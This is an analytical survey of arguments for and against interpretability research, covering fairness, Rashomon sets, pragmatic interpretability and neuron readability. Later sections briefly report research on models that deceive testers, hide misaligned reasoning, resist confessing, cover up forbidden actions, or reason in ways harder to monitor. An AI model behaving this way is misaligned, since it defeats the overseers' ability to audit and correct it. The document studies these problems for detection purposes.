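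At least one baseline should be behavioural. *CorrectGuard* (2026) shows that behavioural methods can work on unfamiliar data. It predicts the mistakes of guardrails (models that screen what users send to an AI system) without access to the guardrails' internals. Its most consistent methods put examples in a language model's prompt. On datasets held back from the predictor, these methods were 10 to 26 percentage points more accurate at judging whether the guardrail was right than assuming it always was.

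If correct answers for the new data are available at a reasonable price, the simplest baseline is to get some and check the model against them. Suppose a hospital has doctors check a model's diagnoses for 100 new patients, and 80 are right. The model's accuracy on such patients is then probably between about 72% and 88%, and estimating this doesn't require a causal variable. But the check doesn't show which of the next thousand diagnoses will be wrong. A method that reads activations could help with that if it flags more of the errors than the model's own confidence does.

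## Proposals to drop, narrow or rebuild the three reasons

In several of the cases so far, an ordinary test did at least as well as an interpretability tool. Some critics conclude that fairness, trustworthiness and right reasons are poor grounds for interpreting a model. Others accept these grounds but want different models, clearer definitions or more modest goals. The argument they dispute has three premises: behavioural tests leave an important question open, a tool shows what the model's output depends on, and someone can act on what the tool shows.

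### Reaching the same goals without interpretation

The philosopher Maya Krishnan disputes the first premise in *Against Interpretability* (2020). Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. People seldom want an interpretation for its own sake. They want it as a means to something else, such as preventing discrimination or justifying their reliance on a model.
2. They can often reach those goals in other ways. Someone worried about discrimination can compare a model's outcomes across groups, for example.
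3. Researchers who treat the lack of an interpretation as the problem itself will therefore overlook solutions that don't involve one.

Good evidence supports the second step. Karvonen and Marks discovered hiring bias by changing the names on résumés, and McCoy and colleagues exposed BERT's word-matching shortcut with new test sentences. In both cases, though, the researchers already suspected the problem they were testing for.

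Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, think the argument fails at this point. They ask why anyone should explain a model that is accurate and scores well on fairness metrics, and give two answers. One is that these metrics need personal data, such as people's gender and race, which most countries heavily regulate. An explanation may not need such data. If it shows that the word "Woman" in "Member of Woman's Chess Club" affected a hiring recommendation, the employer has a warning of possible bias without knowing any applicant's gender.

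That answer is weaker than it looks, because the employer could also change "Woman's" to "Men's" and rerun the model, which requires no data about real applicants either.

Their other, better answer is that metrics cover only the attributes somebody thought to measure, and some harmful patterns are too odd for anyone to list in advance. They cite an investigation of automated hiring. A hospital needed people to enter patient data into a computer, but its system accepted only candidates with programming experience. Another system rejected applicants for a clerk's job if they didn't mention floor-buffing. Once someone has found such a pattern, a metric can measure the damage and help prevent a recurrence.

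These examples support the first premise but not the second. They show that faults nobody has listed can do harm, but human investigators found those faults. In the blind tests by Adebayo and colleagues, explanation tools were least useful for this kind of fault.

Krishnan's argument also concerns practical goals, so it doesn't apply to scientific ones. Madsen and colleagues give the example of drug discovery, where an explanation can suggest which part of a genetic sequence is responsible for making a protein. The explanation may be wrong, but researchers can check it in the laboratory.

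### Explanations as the law understands them

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, attack the third premise on behalf of the people whom a decision affects. They begin with why the law asks human decision-makers for reasons, and find four purposes:

- **Better decisions.** An official who must write down reasons thinks more slowly and avoids decisions that would be hard to defend.
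- **Due process.** People who know the reasons for a decision can challenge it.
- **Human agency.** Giving reasons treats the person as someone who is owed an answer, and it lets the official act as a responsible person too.
- **Authority.** People accept decisions more readily when reasons come with them.

Most of these purposes depend on how giving reasons affects the person who decides. Concerns about reputation or an appeal don't influence a model, so an explanation that a tool produces afterwards can't have made the decision more careful. The model has no agency to respect either. It is also hard to produce what lawyers would call an explanation with these tools. A legal reason usually rests on a rule broader than the case and justifies the decision, whereas a feature attribution only lists what affected the output.

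Machine explanations do serve the fourth purpose well, and this worries Wasserman Rozen and colleagues most, because a persuasive explanation can make people accept even a bad decision. They conclude that a right to explanation could sometimes do more harm than good.

The model rejected Todd Baker, but his résumé got an interview under another name. He would probably have been less inclined to complain if he had read the model's plausible reasons for rejecting him.

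The best reply is that a duty to explain falls on organisations, which do worry about their reputations. A bank that must justify every refusal might choose a model that it can explain, or drop a factor it would be embarrassed to name. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues describe this kind of discipline, which here affects the bank's choice of model. Some explanations also help people challenge a decision. An applicant who learns that the model used the wrong income can send in her payslips. But this works only if the explanation is faithful, and a law that requires an explanation does not guarantee that it will be.

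The law doesn't always require reasons for a decision. Jurors give none, and the legal system relies on their deliberation to restrain bad judgement. By the same logic, a regulator could require a lender to test its model thoroughly and publish the results, and put less emphasis on explanations of individual decisions. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues object only to explanations for the public, and accept that developers find explanations useful for repairing models.

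### Using models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects the second premise for post-hoc tools. As Madsen and colleagues summarise her 2019 position, nobody can faithfully explain a model that wasn't designed to be explained, so using such models for important decisions is too risky. That risk is unnecessary if a model that people can read is just as accurate.

Whether readable models are as accurate is therefore crucial. In an interview with Scallan (2026), in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin argues that they often are, because most datasets allow many equally good models. She calls these a Rashomon set, after the Japanese film. In symbols, the set is

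R(ε) = { f in F : loss(f) ≤ loss(f*) + ε }

F is the family of models under consideration, f* is the most accurate of them, and ε is how much accuracy we are willing to give up. If R(ε) is large, it probably contains a simple model.

Noise in the data makes models harder to tell apart. Suppose a complex model is wrong about 5% of patients and a simple one about 8%, but the hospital recorded 30% of the yes-or-no outcomes wrongly, at random. The error that the hospital measures is

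measured error = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) · true error

where ρ is the share of wrong records. With ρ = 0.3, the complex model seems to be wrong 32.0% of the time and the simple one 33.2%. The gap has shrunk from 3 points to 1.2. On a test of 1,000 patients, chance alone typically moves each figure by about 1.5 points, so the hospital would struggle to tell which model is better.

In this example the complex model really is better, so noise alone shows only that the data give little reason to prefer it. Rudin makes the stronger claim that simple models will perform as well as complex ones under very general conditions, and says she and her collaborators have proved several such results.

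A large Rashomon set would help people find models that are fair and right for the right reasons, whether or not those models are readable. If hundreds of models are equally accurate, a bank can look for one that also meets a fairness constraint, and a hospital can look for one in which asthma raises the predicted risk. Rudin adds that a variable may matter a lot in one good model and not at all in another, so an explanation of a single model is a poor guide to which variables matter in general.

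The evidence is strongest for tables of data in which each column means something to a person. Rudin gives loan decisions, criminal risk predictions and many healthcare problems as examples. She came to this view while working on New York's power grid, where complex models suggested repairs that made no sense. Engineers could read the simple models and point out mistakes in them and in the data, and the simple models ended up more accurate. The pneumonia records are another example, since simple and complex models made about the same number of errors on them.

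Readable models also have limits. The one Caruana and colleagues built still learned the asthma pattern, although a doctor could see it in the model. In the experiments with apartment prices, seeing the formula made people worse at correcting its errors, so the third premise can fail even when the second holds.

It is much less clear that Rudin's argument extends to language models. A paragraph of text has no short list of meaningful columns. Madsen and colleagues say that basic readable models such as decision trees can't compete with pretrained language models, and that most companies lack the expertise to build anything more advanced. Attempts to make neural networks readable have usually succeeded for only part of the network. For example, a neural modular network answers a question by generating a small program such as find-max-num(filter(find())). The program is readable, but each of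 its three steps is another neural network.

An employer could use a language model to extract facts from a résumé, such as years of experience, and then make the decision with a readable formula. That would limit the problem to the extraction step but not remove it, because the language model might still describe the same career more generously under one name than another.

### Sorting out which property depends on which

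Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI*, want to keep the desiderata but stop treating them as a list. Lipton, for instance, listed trust and fairness side by side. They argue that higher-level goals such as trust and accountability depend on more basic properties such as faithfulness and robustness, and that researchers should establish the basic ones first.

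They reviewed the literature and classified each desideratum by what it is a property of, what purpose it serves, and what kind of justification it has. The first distinction clears up much confusion. The table applies it to the three reasons and to "right reasons".

| Desideratum | What it is a property of | What someone has to change if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | The model | The model's design or training |
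| Robustness on new data | The model | The model's design or training |
| Right reasons | The model | The model's design or training |
| Faithful explanation | The explanation method | The method |
| Trust | The user | What the user knows or experiences |
| Accountability | The organisation | Its rules and procedures |

All three reasons for interpreting a model concern properties of the model itself, which explanations help us check. A faithful explanation makes that check reliable, but it isn't a fourth goal of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues warn that people who confuse the model's properties with the faithfulness of its explanations may try to fix a biased model by improving its explanations.

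Their method is to map which desiderata depend on which, judge which are technically feasible, and turn those into tasks that researchers can score. For example, whether radiologists should trust an X-ray model at a new hospital depends on whether the model is robust, which depends partly on whether it uses the old hospital's tag. An explanation can help only if it faithfully shows whether the model uses the tag. So the first task is to train a model to rely on a tag and check whether the explanation method reveals this, as Adebayo and colleagues did.

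This puts the three premises in order without refuting any of them. Asking whether a doctor can act on an explanation (premise 3) is pointless until somebody has shown that the explanation is accurate (premise 2).

However, Zhang and colleagues derived their structure of dependencies from published definitions and their own discussions, and they acknowledge that their judgements are interpretive. Some of the dependencies look doubtful as empirical claims. People readily trust models because of unfaithful explanations, so only deserved trust can depend on faithfulness. Even deserved trust may not, since a model can earn it by passing enough relevant tests, without any explanation. Wang and colleagues also found that a more faithful method isn't necessarily better at detecting bias. Anyone who uses such a structure should test each dependency.

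Fairness also requires choosing a definition, and no experiment can settle that choice. Some formal definitions are incompatible, as the survey by Deck and colleagues notes, so Zhang and colleagues say that choosing among them requires a higher-order argument about which standard should prevail.

### Verification, and models built to be checked

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) would replace much more. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by nearly fifty researchers, they argue that post-hoc explanations for users face a dilemma. If the explanation comes from a second model that matches the original completely, the original was never a black box and didn't need explaining. If the second model differs, it is unfaithful, or nobody knows how faithful it is.

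The dilemma overlooks explanations that are accurate but incomplete. One such explanation is that Lapuschkin and colleagues' horse classifier relied on the source tag, which leaves out nearly everything else about the classifier. Completeness also doesn't make an explanation readable, since an exact copy of a network with billions of weights would be perfectly faithful but explain nothing.

Afroogh and colleagues also make a more practical complaint. They cite a review of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021, which found that most gave shallow support. Users benefited most when they could interact with a system and see it adapt, but few systems allowed this.

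They propose replacing explanations for users with certification by qualified experts, who would check a model's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. This would support reliance, by which they mean depending on a system because it performs consistently, without needing to understand it. They also call for better scientific foundations, systems suited to particular groups of users, and continued technical analysis of models by specialists. Like Wasserman Rozen and colleagues, they would stop explaining models to the public but let engineers keep using their tools to analyse them.

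Their main proposal works only if behavioural tests are enough, which contradicts the first premise. Verification would have caught some of the faults in earlier cases. For example, a doctor who saw the pneumonia model rate an asthma patient as low-risk would probably have objected. Verification would have been less help in detecting that the COVID-19 networks relied on the position of patients' shoulders, because that shortcut also worked on X-rays from elsewhere.

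Madsen and colleagues take a different route. They think that readable models and post-hoc explanations have both produced few successes, and they describe three emerging alternatives:

- Design models so that researchers can easily measure whether an explanation is faithful.
- Train models so that their explanations become faithful.
- Develop models that produce an explanation along with each prediction.

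The first alternative would make it safer to test faithfulness by deleting words. A developer could train the model from the start on texts with missing words, so that it can handle deletions. This seems the most promising of the three, because it makes the second premise testable before anyone relies on it. The second alternative has some support from Hornischer and Leitgeb's work, in which a variant of their training penalty made explanations more faithful. The third needs the most caution, because language models already produce written reasoning that explains their answers, and it often omits hints that changed those answers. Madsen and colleagues themselves warn that researchers could take faithfulness for granted again, as they did with attention.

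### Giving up on a complete account of the network

Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the working parts of a network and how they combine to produce its behaviour. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers should give it less attention, pointing out that years of effort have produced few practical results. They attribute this to the fact that large networks are complex systems, like the weather, in which behaviour emerges from a vast number of small interactions. A description short enough for a person to understand will therefore leave out too much. They would rather start with large-scale patterns in the activations and work down to smaller parts only where necessary.

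This is an objection to the second premise, but only for one family of tools. Karvonen and Marks's edit to reduce hiring bias is the kind of method Hendrycks and Hiscott favour, since it used average activations for each group and didn't identify any mechanisms inside the model.

The best reply is that most practical questions don't require a complete account. Meteorologists can't give a short description of the whole atmosphere, but they can often explain why a particular storm formed. Marks and colleagues likewise improved a biased classifier after inspecting 67 features, without describing the rest of the language model.

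In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, and measures progress by experiment. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Neel Nanda believes the most ambitious version of the programme is "probably dead".

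A project in the new style begins with a proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for the real goal. Nanda and colleagues recommend trying the simplest methods on it first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe, and inventing something more complex only after these fail. They still allow projects driven by curiosity, within a time limit and with a proxy task at the end as a check. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude recognises that it is being tested, where adding a direction to the activations worked better than more complex methods.

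In effect, the programme makes the first premise a research rule by requiring that a new tool help researchers answer a question that simpler methods could not. Earlier results suggest this rule is wise. For example, sparse autoencoders seemed less impressive after Smith and colleagues compared them with plain probes on harmful prompts.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that comparing interpretability methods with tests that treat the model as a black box is unfair. Interpretability methods require more resources, so if researchers keep only the methods that win on a metric, they will discard work that produces understanding. The paper adds that tools that describe activations in sentences may fail on both metrics and understanding, since nobody can trace which part of the activations produced a sentence and the tool may report thoughts the model never had.

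The other objection comes from a commenter on the post, who suggests that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton could hardly have foreseen how mechanics would benefit the world, especially before he had worked it out.

Both are good reasons to fund basic research, but neither justifies using a particular tool today. A hospital that wants to know whether its X-ray model is safe should use whatever method tests that best, and shouldn't rely on circuits now just because they might one day explain everything.

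### The case for urgency

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* for a much larger and faster research effort. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes him as calling our ignorance of how AI systems work "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Goodfire's *Intentional Design* recounts that he compared AI to a bus that we can't stop but can steer. His reasons for urgency were that models are becoming powerful quickly and that a model might deceive the people who test it. If developers could reliably look inside a model, they could find such faults before releasing it. He set Anthropic the goal of being able to detect most model problems through interpretability by 2027.

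Deception strongly supports the first premise, because a model that can detect what testers want can behave accordingly. It doesn't support the second, because an urgent need for reliable tools doesn't make the available ones reliable. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, the internal tools helped least with the models that had the strongest training against confessing.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on fully understanding models by breaking them down into parts. The team now puts more effort into work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It aims to detect misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words, and to find the causes of bad behaviour that has already happened, such as cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

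Lindsey's reasons are close to Amodei's, though Lindsey's goal is narrower. Developers have relied on reading what models write, and this may be getting less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

This is better evidence for the first premise than anything available in 2025, since it shows that a behavioural method has become less useful on current models. It is uncertain how much internal tools can make up for the loss, since most of the ones Zhong and colleagues tested did not reliably help an auditor when a model didn't explain itself truthfully.

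The new priorities also fit some of the three reasons better than others. Finding out what a model was thinking when it attacked a system concerns why the model acted, and predicting how training will shape its later behaviour concerns trustworthiness. The main priorities Lindsey announces do not include stereotypes.

### Whether neurons are already readable

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata disputes the assumption behind the retreat from complete explanations, that networks are hopelessly tangled. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and earlier helped establish the view he now rejects.

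On that view, a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron, which is called superposition. A well-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If the view is right, a neuron's activity means little by itself, and researchers need a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

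Cammarata disputes it, arguing that researchers, himself included, misread the original examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, he found that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. He also blames the messiest neurons on flaws in the network's design. When he trained a version of InceptionV1 with later improvements but the same size and data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

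He estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, when a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In a project he started at OpenAI, published in 2023, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

The percentage depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who has watched the neuron develop can see the connection, but the more readily researchers count such responses as one job, the higher the percentage will be. Cammarata admits that his figures depend on such thresholds and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

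Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a follow-up on which Cammarata is also an author, tested the idea more systematically on another Qwen model. They found three things:

- Few neurons matter at any moment. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.
- Most neurons have a single function, or one that matters far more than the others.
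- Short descriptions predict what neurons do. With a description, another model could tell text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating a neuron's strong activity from its description undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be undone.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, since a passage about Colorado is easy to tell from a random one. The simulation is a harder test and better evidence. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons have unrelated functions.

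Some support comes from outside the company. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. One neuron adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. An automatic description of when that neuron activates doesn't mention John, so earlier researchers may have found neurons confusing partly because they looked only at inputs.

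Critics doubt that this makes a whole model understandable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word or piece of a word to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed was about twenty times as high because the largest model has so many more neurons. The sparsity that Tigges and colleagues found in one model therefore doesn't mean that a person would have less to read in larger models.

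*Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models. His figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because a researcher could label every neuron in a model without knowing how thousands of them combine to reject a job applicant.

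The Information reports in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This commercial interest is a reason to want independent tests of Cammarata's claim, but not to dismiss the results.

If Cammarata is right, the second premise becomes easier to satisfy. An auditor could study the network directly, without a sparse autoencoder that loses information and may miss the relevant feature. But the auditor would still need to find out which neurons affect a decision, and whether a neuron represents "doctor" or "male". A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text also may not fit in unfamiliar situations. This matters because researchers first wanted to reverse-engineer language models to explain and anticipate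 unexpected behaviour, as testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

A blind test would help settle how useful readable neurons are. Researchers could give some auditors the neuron descriptions for models with concealed behaviours, like those Sheshadri and colleagues built, and see whether those auditors find more of the behaviours than auditors who can only question the models.
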